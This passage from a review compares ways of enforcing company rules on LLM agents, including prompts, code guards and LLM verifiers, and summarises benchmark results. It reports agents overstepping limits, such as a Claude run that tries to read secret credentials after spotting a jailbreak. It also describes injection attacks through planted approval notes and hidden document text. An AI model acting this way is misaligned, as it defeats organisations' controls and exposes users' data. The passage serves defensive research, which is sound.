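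The study also tested whether enforcement discourages attempts. In some runs, code outside the model blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool outputs. With neutral instructions, this reduced the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the agent's reply by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Enforcement had no detectable effect on the share of runs with a forbidden attempt. The largest difference for any model was 4.5 points, but the test could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 10 to 13 points.

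The design made a deterrent effect very unlikely to appear. The agent had no information about the enforcement until the code blocked a call, and by then the run already counted as containing an attempt. A fair test of deterrence would warn the agent beforehand or count further attempts after the first block. Cartagena and Teixeira leave the agent's behaviour after a block to future work.

Knowing about a guard could make a model less careful. In one run, Claude recognised a jailbreak and wrote that it should not cooperate. It then reasoned that the tools' own access controls could determine whether the user had permission, and tried to read four secret credentials. The guard blocked the calls. This is a single example, but it suggests that an organisation that adds a guard can't assume the model will be as careful as before.

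Someone who wants the model to keep the rules can reply that developers should train it on tool calls as well as text. Cartagena and Teixeira propose this themselves and suggest that the code that flags forbidden calls could supply the training signal. They did not train a model, so their study does not test the proposal.

In their results, DeepSeek V3.2's score for avoiding forbidden calls rose from 21% to 50% when the instructions encouraged tool use, but mainly because the model made fewer calls of any kind. Training that rewards a model only for avoiding forbidden calls could produce the same inactivity, so the reward would also have to depend on finishing permitted tasks.

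### General instructions, guardrails and detailed rules

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardianAgentBench*, compared safety instructions with guardrails. Most of the team works at Vectara, which sells a platform for running agents. The benchmark has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service, and a run succeeds only if both the agent's actions and its answer are correct. The instructions were general and were added to the prompt. The guardrail checked each proposed call before it ran and reported any problem to the agent. The agent could try again up to twice before the system blocked the call and alerted a person.

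The instructions had almost no effect on the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 0.4 points and GPT-5.2 Pro lost 0.3, although the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 5.5. The guardrails did better than the instructions with all six models, adding 2.8 to 7.7 points. With Claude Opus 4.5, they turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and only 2 of 429 successes into failures.

This comparison mostly measures competence, so it is weaker evidence against relying on the model than it looks. The three guardrails check for bad arguments, skipped steps and unnecessary calls, not forbidden actions. Nearly half of Claude Opus 4.5's failures were missing tool calls, such as not checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event. Some of these omissions might break a company's procedures, but many are ordinary mistakes.

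Naik and colleagues describe the guardrails as rule-based, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the judgements. The same model wrote the scenarios and graded the runs, so the guardrails may have steered agents towards answers it would grade highly. The guarded agent also received feedback and extra attempts, but the agent with only a longer prompt did not. A fairer test would let the longer-prompt agent review its own work and try again.

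A separate checker can also make the same mistakes as the agent. *OSGuard* (2026) tested guardrails for agents that operate a computer. The best one judged 79.9% of individual actions correctly but did substantially worse on actions from full tasks with added hazards. The situations that misled the agents were also hard for the guardrails to recognise.

Naik and colleagues tested general instructions, so a defender of this view can reply that an organisation should write its rules in detail. The best evidence for this is Abdullah X's delegation experiment, which recorded no violation attempts in 384 runs with a detailed prompt. But in *ScopeBench*, even Claude Opus 4.8 crossed a clearly stated boundary in 30% of runs.

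Detailed rules can also become too numerous for a model to follow. In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 200 tasks with an average of seven kinds of constraint each. These included limits on the number of tool calls, rules about their order, and requirements for the length and format of the answer. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved only 18.2% of the tasks without breaking a constraint. Every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of its runs.

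That last figure sounds worse than it is because each added rule is another chance to fail, as in *ST-WebAgentBench*. The tasks were also difficult even without the rules, so the rules only partly explain the low success rate.

After each violation, code sent the model an explanation of what it had done wrong, but this helped only some of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations, the best result, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34.2% of the tasks if corrected violations were forgiven, but only 14.8% if they weren't. Forgiving a corrected violation makes sense when the model can rewrite a wrongly formatted answer before anyone uses it, but not when it has already sent an email to the wrong person.

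The models had particular trouble with limits on the total number of tool calls. Ye and colleagues suspect that training encourages this by rewarding models for reaching an answer through trial and error. But enforcing such a limit requires no understanding of intent or context, so a simple counter outside the model can do it exactly.

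## The view that code outside the model should enforce the rules

People who favour external enforcement want ordinary code to enforce as many rules as possible. The model may propose any tool call, but the code decides whether it runs, so nobody has to predict how the model will treat a rule. For example, a counter that halts an agent after its twentieth tool call works equally well whether the model keeps track of the limit, misinterprets it or follows a planted instruction to ignore it.

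Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, argue for this view for companies that can't tolerate a single bad incident. In their tests on airline tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule that code could have enforced from 52% to 20%. That is a large improvement, but a company that could lose its patient database in one mistake needs to know that certain actions are impossible. Hong and colleagues recommend what they call symbolic guardrails, which make decisions using explicit rules, and would use guards that rely on a second model only for the rules that code can't handle.

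### Why a penalty is weaker than a prohibition

Developers can also train an agent to avoid violations by penalising them. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for agents in regulated industries, uses a small calculation to show why this is not equivalent to forbidding them. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth nothing or a risky one. The risky action breaks a rule with probability p, which costs a penalty M, and otherwise earns a gain G. Its expected value is

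(1 − p)G − pM

which is positive whenever p < G / (G + M). With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 990, an agent that maximises its expected reward takes the risk whenever the chance of a violation is below 1%. Raising the penalty to 9,990 only moves that threshold to 0.1%. For any finite penalty, some violations are rare enough to be worth the risk. A hard constraint removes the risky action from the options, however large the gain.

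The argument is limited, because a developer who knows p can choose a penalty large enough for that case, and a trained language model only loosely resembles an agent that maximises expected reward. The argument still shows why discouraging an action through training is different from preventing it.

Besanson distinguishes hard constraints, which the agent may never violate, from soft constraints, which it may exceed for a stated penalty. Code should check a hard constraint before a tool call runs, or during the call if it takes time. It can check a soft constraint during or after the call and respond by logging the excess or slowing the agent down. Under Besanson's escalation constraints, a person decides whether to allow the action, with a deadline that depends on how long the action stays reversible. If nobody answers in time, the system denies the action.

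### Conditions for enforcement to work

In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, the guarded agent committed no hard violations as long as the checks were exact. When he added errors to the checks, violations returned in line with the errors. This follows almost directly from the design, but it shows that the guard moves risk from the model to the checks and everything they depend on.

Every consequential action has to pass through the check. An agent that can type arbitrary commands on a computer may be able to change the booking database without using the booking tool, so guarding only that tool may not protect the database. Millstone and colleagues keep the credential for the service behind their boundary so that the agent can't contact the service directly. If their software can't interpret a kind of call, they require the boundary to deny it or the organisation to govern it separately.

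The written policy has to be correct, because code enforces it every time, including its mistakes and omissions.

A guard must base its decisions on facts from a source the agent can't alter. Millstone and colleagues attach the agent's identity to each call outside the arguments that the model writes, because an agent that could choose its own identity could escape its restrictions. Hong and colleagues' airline guard is weaker because it relies on the agent to supply the user's ID. It adds the ID to the cancellation tool's arguments, and code compares what the agent enters with the ID of the ticket's owner. This catches an agent that confuses two customers, but an agent that has already looked up the ticket could copy the owner's ID and pass the check even if the customer is someone else.

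If the guard can't complete a check, it has to treat the failure as an error and deny the call. Treating missing information as "false" can let a forbidden call through. Suppose a refund is allowed if the account is not flagged for fraud. If the fraud lookup fails and the code records "flagged" as false, then "not flagged" becomes true and the refund goes through.

Millstone and colleagues tested a boundary built on these principles that can also remove records or fields from tool results before the model reads them. This lets the agent use the permitted part of a document without seeing the rest. They ran 3,621 trials with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which track work and support requests. A trial failed if protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change took effect. In the main comparison, the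 boundary reduced the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%.

The share of requests the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. But the share of trials in which they did useful work without a leak or other failure rose by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). Evidently, many of the requests fulfilled without guards had also involved a leak or other failure.

### The envelope as a set of actions

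*Toward a Science of Intent* gives a formal definition of what such a boundary should permit. It is a conceptual paper with no experiments. Let A be the set of actions available to the agent at some moment. The delegation envelope D is the subset that passes four tests:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

The symbol ∧ means "and". The semantic test σ checks whether the action fits the user's request, and the evidentiary test ε checks whether it rests on permitted and current information. The procedural test π checks whether the agent is using an approved method, and the institutional test ι checks whether the agent has the authority to take the action. For a fixed list of actions, making any test stricter can shrink the envelope but cannot enlarge it.

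The paper's example is an agent that must rebook a business trip because a meeting has moved. The new flight must arrive before the meeting (semantic), and the agent must use seat and fare data less than 15 minutes old (evidentiary). It must check the company's travel policy before searching for alternatives (procedural). It may act on its own only if the new flight is domestic, is in the same cabin, and costs at most $200 more (institutional).

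In this example, the agent may place a temporary hold on a fare and draft a message about the change on its own. It must ask about a fare increase close to the $200 limit and escalate or abstain if the trip is international.

The formula alone doesn't create the duty to ask, because it only classifies every action as inside or outside the limit. An organisation that wants the agent to ask near the limit has to define "near", for example as any increase between $180 and $200.

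The tests may also be uncertain, since the agent has to infer some of the facts from emails or documents. The paper therefore defines a second envelope, which contains an action only if

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) is the severity of the action, and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. If each of the four tests independently has a 95% chance of being satisfied, the probability that all four hold is about 81%. That is enough for a fare hold with a threshold of 80%, but not for a purchase with a threshold of 99%. This version is more flexible but gives up the certainty that made external enforcement attractive. If a model estimates the probability, an overconfident estimate can let a forbidden action through.

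A gate in working software usually tests simpler things. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe one with three checks, all of which must pass:

- the tool is on the list for this task;
- impact of the call ≤ the smaller of the caller's ceiling and the tool's own cap;
- an external service grants clearance for this user, tool and set of arguments.

Reading has an impact of 0, writing 1 and deleting 2. Whoever starts the task sets the impact ceiling, and the model can't change it. If a user asks the agent to delete a file in a session with a ceiling of 1, the gate blocks the call. The clearance service handles local knowledge, such as which zones a drone may enter, and the gate denies the call if the service doesn't respond.

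These checks cover authority well but do little to check meaning or evidence. A permitted write to the wrong customer's booking has the same impact score as a write to the right one, so only the clearance service could catch it. Guerin and Guerin measured how fast agents worked and how many tasks they completed, but not how many violations the gate prevented.

### How LeanGuard checks a call

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a guard that can apply much more specific rules. They write the policy in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. The agent makes ordinary tool calls, which the guard intercepts, and never writes Lean itself.

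For each call, the guard takes a snapshot of the database and extracts the facts needed to apply the policy. It also keeps a record of earlier events. Text in a tool's output does not count as evidence, so a planted note claiming that the customer has already approved an exchange does not affect the decision.

A policy contains permits, requirements and forbids. The guard allows a call c only if

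(at least one permit holds for c) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no applicable forbid holds) ∧ (no relevant check produced an error)

A call that matches no permit fails by default. Some rules are state predicates, which look at current facts, such as whether an order is still pending. Others use three operators that look back over the record:

- PREVIOUS: the condition held at the last relevant event;
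- ONCE: a matching event happened at some earlier point;
- SINCE: a condition has held continuously since some earlier event.

A policy writer can limit each operator to a period of time, or to events that concern the same person, conversation or order.

If the guard allows the call, it records the attempt before sending the call. If a refund request then times out and nobody knows whether the money has gone, the attempt is already on record, so a retry can't pay the refund twice. A customer's confirmation is valid only once and only for the exact action shown, so a "yes" to one exchange doesn't authorise another.

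If the guard denies the call, the agent receives the names of the failed rules and a hint in plain language, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The agent can then correct the problem and try again.

Sankar and colleagues prove that the checking program allows a call only if it satisfies the written policy under a separate, formal definition of what the policy means. The computer checks the proof when someone builds the policy, so this check doesn't delay calls. The proof rules out a class of programming errors in the guard. It doesn't show that the policy matches what the company intended or that the database is accurate.

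### One rule, step by step

Take the rule that a phone company's agent must identify the customer before it changes a line. In simplified form, a change to line L requires

ONCE(the agent identified customer C in this conversation) ∧ owner(L) = C

The first part needs the record of earlier events, and the second needs the database. Suppose a caller asks the agent to suspend a line, and the agent immediately tries to suspend it.

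| Proposed call | What the guard finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend line L | No identified customer in the record | Deny, with a hint to identify the customer |
| Look up the customer | Nothing that prevents it | Allow, and record that the customer is C |
| Suspend line L again | C is in the record and owns L | Allow, if the other rules hold |
| Suspend line M | C is in the record, but someone else owns M | Deny |

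The first and third calls are identical, so a guard that checked only the call and the current database couldn't tell them apart. The fourth call shows why the record isn't enough either, since identifying one customer shouldn't give the agent access to every customer's lines.

### Repairing a denied call

LeanGuard also describes a program that searches for a permitted call close to the denied one. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the program can propose 40 instead, as long as the task allows a smaller amount. It returns a new call only with a proof that the policy permits it.

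Sankar and colleagues ran this search on denials from their experiments after the runs had ended, so no agent received a repair. Of 1,613 denials, 252 resulted from the values of the arguments, which is the kind of problem an edit can fix. The program found a permitted edit for 88 of them, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of the other denials needed an earlier step, the customer's approval, a different tool, or no call at all.

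A permitted edit isn't always what the customer wants. Sixty-four of the repairs sent a refund to the original payment method, which may be the only option under the policy. Eighteen changed the payment for a new flight from a travel certificate to a card, which a customer might reasonably object to. In 22 cases, the agent later made the same edit on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The repairs therefore resemble what successful agents do, but it is unknown whether giving them to an agent would help.

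### What LeanGuard prevented and what it cost

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, using five models from the Qwen family. The largest has 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A model drafted the policies from the benchmark's text, and people corrected the drafts. The final policies contain 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean.

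Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 runs. In the guarded runs, the guard stopped 1,702 calls, and none of them took effect. The count of 33 is a minimum because the researchers could not reconstruct afterwards whether a customer had given proper consent. The true number is probably much higher, since 338 of the calls the guard stopped were changes that the customer had not confirmed.

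The cost in completed tasks varied by domain:

| Domain | No guard | Guard without hints | Guard with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All tasks | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The overall loss of 1.8 points with hints could be chance (p = 0.21), but the loss of 3.8 points without them probably isn't (p = 0.007). Success in retail fell more, by about eight points. The researchers also ran one model four times on each task in the benchmark's official test set, and its retail success fell from 86.9% to 75.0%, so the retail loss is probably real.

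Some of the effect may come from the rules themselves rather than from enforcing them. Two of the rules are stricter than the benchmark's own policy. One of these, which limits how often an agent can modify a retail order, applied to 158 of the stopped calls. A separate model also stood in for the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes made mistakes.

The hints helped agents recover from denials, but not often. With hints, agents later met the missing requirement and carried out 48 of 526 denied actions (9.1%), compared with 34 of 620 (5.5%) without hints. Many of the denied actions had no permitted version, so even a perfect agent would not reach 100%.

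A second experiment used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with a guard that let agents read certain records but not change anything. The success rate of attacks in the user's instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of attacks planted in outside content fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many required changes that the envelope didn't allow. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely require changes, their success rate stayed at 75%, while that of attacks in the user's instructions fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

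### How many written rules code can enforce

The LeanGuard team chose which rules to put into code, so their results don't show how much of a typical policy code can cover. To measure this, Hong and colleagues searched 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security for rules precise enough to check, and found them in only seven. Most of the others stated no rules, so agents had to infer them. For example, agents were supposed to refuse to forge a passport even though they hadn't been told to put safety above the user's request.

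They then went through the policies of three benchmarks sentence by sentence. Two of the benchmarks had their own written policies. For the third, MedAgentBench, they had models generate one, since the original benchmark wasn't about safety.

| Benchmark | Agent's work | Relevant requirements | Enforceable in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Airline customer service | 51 | 42 |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 |
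| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 57 | 34 |
| Total | | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple mechanisms. Most were checks on a tool's arguments, such as whether the ticket belongs to the customer. Others included a fixed confirmation step before a cancellation, or a standard message afterward instead of one written by the model. The 74% figure depends on the policies, and the share was much lower for the medical policy (60%), which was not written by a hospital.

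To measure violations, Hong and colleagues ran the agents without enforcement and recorded when a guard would have blocked a call. They gave the agents the full policy in the prompt, then repeated the tasks with the guards switched on.

| Tasks | Model | Unguarded runs that broke an enforceable rule | Success without guards | Success with guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
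| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, hostile user | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

The design of the tools affected how often the medical agent broke rules, even without a guard. The agent in this table had a separate tool for each kind of request. When it instead had two generic tools that let it write its own requests to the server, it broke a rule in 39% of ordinary runs and 78% of runs with a hostile user.

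Success rose in every comparison, but only the gains for the car assistant and the medical agent with separate tools were clearly larger than chance would explain. The airline test has just 50 tasks, so even GPT-4o's 12-point gain is uncertain. The results are good evidence that these guards didn't reduce task completion much, and weaker evidence that they improved it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent is told why and can try again, whereas an unguarded agent would have finished with the wrong result.

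These violation rates look far higher than LeanGuard's, where forbidden changes took effect in 2% of unguarded runs. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted, though the models and rules also differed. Hong and colleagues counted a run if any call would have triggered a guard, or if the agent couldn't supply the information needed for a check. Sankar and colleagues counted only calls that changed the database, and did not count missing consent. Their unguarded agents also made hundreds of calls that broke a rule but changed nothing.

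The remaining 26% of requirements include tone and invented facts, which code can't judge. An organisation can sometimes rewrite such a rule so that code can check it, but the code then enforces a different rule. The airline policy tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that code could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A customer who asked for "something to make up for the lost day" would then get no compensation.

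### Rules about sequences of actions

A guard may need a record of earlier events even if few of its rules depend on them, because those few rules can account for a large share of the violations. Only five of Hong and colleagues' 93 enforceable requirements needed a rule about the order of calls or a way to track where information goes, but in LeanGuard's tests, 17 of the 33 forbidden changes broke a rule about earlier events.

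The number also depends on how the programmer writes the check. A guard can require the customer's ID with every cancellation, which needs no memory, or check its record to see whether the customer was identified earlier. The second method is harder to build but doesn't rely on the agent to supply the correct ID.

For some rules there is no such choice. *Toward a Science of Intent* gives the example of a company that lets a person draft a payment and lets the same person approve payments, but forbids anyone to do both for the same payment. Each action is inside the envelope, and the pair is not. For a sequence of k actions, the paper therefore adds a condition G on the whole:

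D* = {(a₁, …, aₖ) : every aⱼ is inside its envelope ∧ G(a₁, …, aₖ)}

G can also cover running totals. An agent limited to $200 per booking can still spend $2,000 over ten bookings, so a company that cares about the total has to set a separate limit on it and track spending across bookings.

To apply such rules, the guard needs a complete and correctly ordered record of calls. The record should include calls that have started but not finished. Otherwise, two payments made at nearly the same time could each pass the check and together exceed the limit. Keeping the record outside the model also protects it from context compaction.

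A guard can't prevent every bad sequence of actions by checking a record of past events. In the earlier flight-change example, such a guard can block the forbidden new booking but can't undo the cancellation that came before it. To prevent that cancellation, the guard would have to check the two steps together before either one runs, for instance through a single tool that changes the flight.

### What "zero by construction" covers

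Hong and colleagues report that guarded agents broke enforceable rules in 0% of runs. They did not measure this figure, which follows from the design because the guards reject every call that fails a check. Sankar and colleagues replayed the logs of their guarded runs and confirmed that no forbidden call had taken effect.

This zero follows from how the guard works, whereas the earlier result of 0 violations in 384 runs came from a sample. When code blocks every call that a policy denies, more runs add little evidence that denied calls are blocked. The uncertainty is about whether a call can get around the guard, whether the facts it relies on are right, and whether the policy contains the rules that matter.

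The last of these is often the largest gap. In the medical test, Hong and colleagues built guards for 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. One more was already part of the benchmark, and the other ten needed medical knowledge that the researchers didn't have, such as the right dosage units for different drugs. The 0% therefore doesn't cover those ten, or the 23 requirements that code couldn't enforce.

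In LeanGuard's τ²-bench runs, a model judging the transcripts still found violations of the benchmark's policy in 6.5% of runs with the guard and hints, compared with 9.7% without a guard. Some of these verdicts were wrong, including objections to 18 roaming activations that the guard had correctly allowed because the line was abroad. Others concerned real rules missing from the Lean policy, such as the rule that an agent should collect all the items for an exchange before making the change.

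A guard on tool calls also can't stop an agent from harming the user through what it says. In DTap, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, and the guard hadn't allowed a call that changed anything in any of them. The agents misreported a bill, invented a company policy or gave a manipulated diagnosis. For customer-service and travel attacks that needed only text, the guard reduced the success rate from 41.0% to 30.2%.

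Filtering what the agent reads doesn't fully solve this either. In Millstone and colleagues' tests, four answers contained an exact protected value that the agent had reconstructed, though the value had never entered its context. In another trial, the agent inferred something about records it wasn't allowed to see from the number of records a filtered search returned.

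## The view that some rules need a checker that reads the conversation

Code can check a tool's arguments, the database and a record of earlier calls, but it can't reliably tell what a customer meant. Some rules depend on what people said in their own words. For example, a policy may require that the customer agreed to a booking after seeing the details, or that the agent offered insurance and received an answer. On this view, a guard for such rules has to read the conversation, so in practice the guard is a second language model.

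Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, prove that a guard that sees only the proposed call can't enforce such rules reliably. Let A be the call, H everything that happened before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies with the policy. The guard gives each call a score between 0 and 1, and its error is the squared distance from the right answer, which is 1 for a compliant call and 0 for a forbidden one. The lowest average error it can achieve is

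E[p(H, A)(1 − p(H, A))] + E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the extra error from ignoring the history. Suppose that identical booking calls follow a clear "yes" in half of all runs and no confirmation in the other half. A guard that reads the history can be right every time, but a guard that sees only the call can do no better than give every call a score of 0.5, for an average squared error of 0.25. If the second guard has to allow or block, it will be wrong half the time.

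The proof doesn't cover every guard made of code. LeanGuard keeps a record of earlier events, so it can treat two identical calls differently. A checker that reads the conversation therefore adds more when more of the rules depend on what people said.

Kang and colleagues sorted the 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy by hand and found that checking 29 of them (67%) requires either the conversation or the result of an earlier lookup. By their labels, 10 of those 29 need only a lookup, such as whether a flight in the reservation has already been flown, so code with database access can check them. The other 19 (44% of the policy) need the conversation, though a company could make some of them checkable in code by changing its interface, for instance by adding a confirmation button. That is partly why Hong and colleagues could count 42 of 51 airline requirements as enforceable in code.

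### How PolicyGuard checks a call

PolicyGuard places a second model, the verifier, between the agent and its tools. On the airline tasks, the verifier runs only when the agent proposes one of six kinds of change: booking or cancelling a reservation, changing its flights, passengers or bags, or issuing a compensation certificate. It doesn't check lookups or promises the agent makes in conversation.

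The verifier receives the proposed call, the full written policy, the conversation with its tool results, and a checklist for that tool. GPT-5.4 writes the checklists from the policy once, in advance. The verifier marks each item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. It is instructed to treat the checklist as a guide and the policy as the authority, and to trust facts from tool results over the customer's claims.

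If the verifier blocks the call, the agent receives one to three sentences about what is missing and what to do next. For example, an agent that tries to book a flight too early might be told to offer insurance, show the customer the full booking and ask for a final "yes". The advice can include details from the conversation, such as the price.

### What PolicyGuard improved

Kang and colleagues ran each of the 50 airline tasks four times with each of three models. The verifier was always the same model as the agent, so no agent benefited from a stronger model's checks. They also tested ToolGuard, an earlier system whose generated Python checks can look up records but can't read the conversation. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent passed in all four runs.

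| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

PolicyGuard's gains of 12, 6 and 12 points are uncertain because the test had only 50 tasks. The 95% interval runs from 2 to 24 points for GPT-5.4 and from 0 to 26 for Gemini. For Claude, the team ran four more trials and compared average success instead. It rose by 4 points (0.5 to 7.5).

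Across the three models, 20 task attempts passed only with PolicyGuard and 5 passed only without it (p = 0.003). The overall gain is therefore probably real, although the test treats the three models' results as independent when they all come from the same 50 tasks.

Most of the improvement came from the 24 tasks on which the agent should refuse the customer's request. With PolicyGuard, all three models handled all of them correctly in all four runs. Without it, GPT-5.4 and Gemini each did so on 18 tasks and Claude on 23. On the 26 tasks that require a change, GPT-5.4 stayed at 5 passes and Gemini at 6, while Claude rose from 13 to 15. PolicyGuard therefore stopped forbidden changes but had little effect on how much permitted work the agents finished.

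ToolGuard did worse mainly because it blocked 71% to 79% of the changes that agents proposed, while PolicyGuard blocked 37% to 58%. With ToolGuard, Claude's passes on the 26 tasks that require a change fell from 13 to 5.

The airline gains did not clearly carry over to the benchmark's other domains. With GPT-5.4, PolicyGuard raised passes from 68 to 69 of 114 retail tasks and from 22 to 23 of 114 telecom tasks, differences too small to be evidence of improvement.

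Kang and colleagues tested whether the conversation matters by withholding it from a version of the verifier that used the policy without a checklist. Success on the tasks that require a change fell from 26% of runs to none of 104, presumably because the verifier could no longer find the confirmations that the policy requires. This shows that the verifier needs the conversation, but not that it would do better than code with its own record of confirmations, because ToolGuard, the only code guard in the comparison, has no such record.

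GPT-5.4's score rose by 12 points with a separate verifier, but by 4 when it reviewed its own proposed calls with the same policy and checklist. This suggests that a separate verifier adds more than a second look does, but the difference amounts to four tasks with one model.

### Mistakes, attacks and delay

The verifier sometimes made the rigid mistakes that a checker that reads the conversation is supposed to avoid. In one task, Gemini rejected a customer's "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because it wasn't the single word "yes". The agent passed this task in all four runs without the guard and in only one run with it. In another task, the verifier required a formal insurance offer after the customer had already declined insurance.

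The checker also passed calls it should have blocked. In one, it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card had enough money for a $192 fare difference. In another, it accepted a claim that a flight was available on a date when it wasn't. The airline's tools rejected both calls, so no forbidden change took effect. A few lines of code that looked up the card's balance would have caught the first mistake.

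The checklists contain errors. Kang and colleagues compared them with the 43 airline requirements and found that they stated 34 exactly, covered 8 in part and omitted 1, the rule against changing cabin after a flight has been flown. They also gave some passengers a free allowance of three bags instead of four. The verifier has the full policy as well, which makes such errors less dangerous, but it may still miss them.

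A verifier that reads the conversation also reads whatever an attacker puts in it. Kang and colleagues tested this on the 24 refusal tasks with GPT-5.4. When customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, the number of tasks passed in all four runs fell from 24 to 21 with PolicyGuard and stayed at 18 without it. When planted notes in the tool results claimed an administrator's approval, the agent passed 22 tasks with PolicyGuard and 16 without it.

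The checks added between 13 and 45 seconds to the average task, depending on the model, and raised the cost of the runs by 7% to 21%. Using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini to check GPT-5.4 removed nearly all the delay but cut the gain from 12 points to 6.

### Google's semantic governance policies

Google's policy engine checks each proposed tool call against the user's request and the rules of the company deploying the agent. It is available in preview on Google's Gemini platform, where it is called semantic governance policies. According to Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, a language model makes both checks, and the company writes its rules in ordinary language. If a call fails either check, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives a denial message in place of its model's response.

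Google's example is a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule is that quarterly results may go only to company addresses before the earnings release. The judging model allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. In a third case, hidden text in a document tells the agent to delete some drafts, and the judging model denies the deletion because the user didn't ask for it. It would be hard to write a fixed rule for this case, since the agent has permission to delete drafts and the same call would be fine if the user had requested it.

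Some rules in such a system don't need a language model. A sample policy in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires UPS for shipments within the United States and DHL for those within the EU. Ordinary code can check this exactly if the shipping call contains the carrier and the addresses. Google Cloud also uses its ordinary permission system to control access and a separate scanner to mask personal data. The judging model handles cases such as an agent mistakenly opening a credit report that its user is allowed to see.

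Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warns that verdicts "may vary" because a language model produces them. A call that passes today might fail tomorrow in identical circumstances. She recommends that companies review the verdicts in a dry run before enforcing them and keep their other controls. The service can't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece, so agents have to call their models without streaming.

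The judging model bases its decision on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the written rules. Sehrawat therefore advises companies to put any fact that a rule depends on, such as the earnings date, in the agent's instructions. If the date changes and nobody updates the instructions, the judging model will apply the rule correctly but use the old date.

### Facts that are not in the conversation

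Many workplace rules depend on facts of this kind. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". Human resources has left the sheet there temporarily, and only HR staff and managers may see it. Neither the file's name nor the conversation reveals this restriction.

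Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, built PhantomPolicy, a benchmark of such situations. It has 120 cases about email and file sharing. In 60, doing what the user asks breaks a rule, and in the other 60 the request is similar but permitted. Some cases involve a lawyer whose engagement has ended, or a summary for an outside partner that draws on a confidential report. The tools return ordinary business data without labels for confidentiality or access.

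Five models broke the rules in 286 of 300 runs of the risky cases (95%). When Wu and Gong added the company's general rules to the prompt, but not the facts about particular files and people, the models broke the rules in 122 of 300 runs (41%). With the general rules added, the rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. The prompt also told the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised all these rates.

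Some violations are more visible than the title suggests. A simple filter that looked for dollar amounts and words such as "salary" caught 122 of the 304 violations in the runs without rules in the prompt. Wu and Gong didn't test a verifier that reads the whole conversation, which might catch more than the filter. But it couldn't determine from the conversation whether the new engineer is allowed to see the sheet, so at best it could hold the call and ask.

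Their own guard, Sentinel, looks up the missing facts. Its record of 30 contacts and 40 documents includes who may read each document and whether each contact is still active. Sentinel also logs every file the agent reads. When the agent proposes to send, share or delete something, Sentinel applies the change to a temporary copy of the record and tests the result against seven rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks for clarification.

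Suppose the agent reads an overview meant for partners and a confidential financial report, then proposes to email a combined summary to an outside partner. Sentinel adds a link from each document to that partner. The link from the report breaks the rule that internal information must not go outside the company, so Sentinel blocks the email. It would also block an email that used nothing from the report. A model that read the email might be able to tell whether it contained information from the report.

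Wu and Gong applied Sentinel to completed runs, so they measured how well it detected violations, not whether a blocked agent could still finish its task. Sentinel caught 267 of the 304 violations (88%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 295 permitted runs. For 10 of the 37 violations it missed, it would have asked for clarification.

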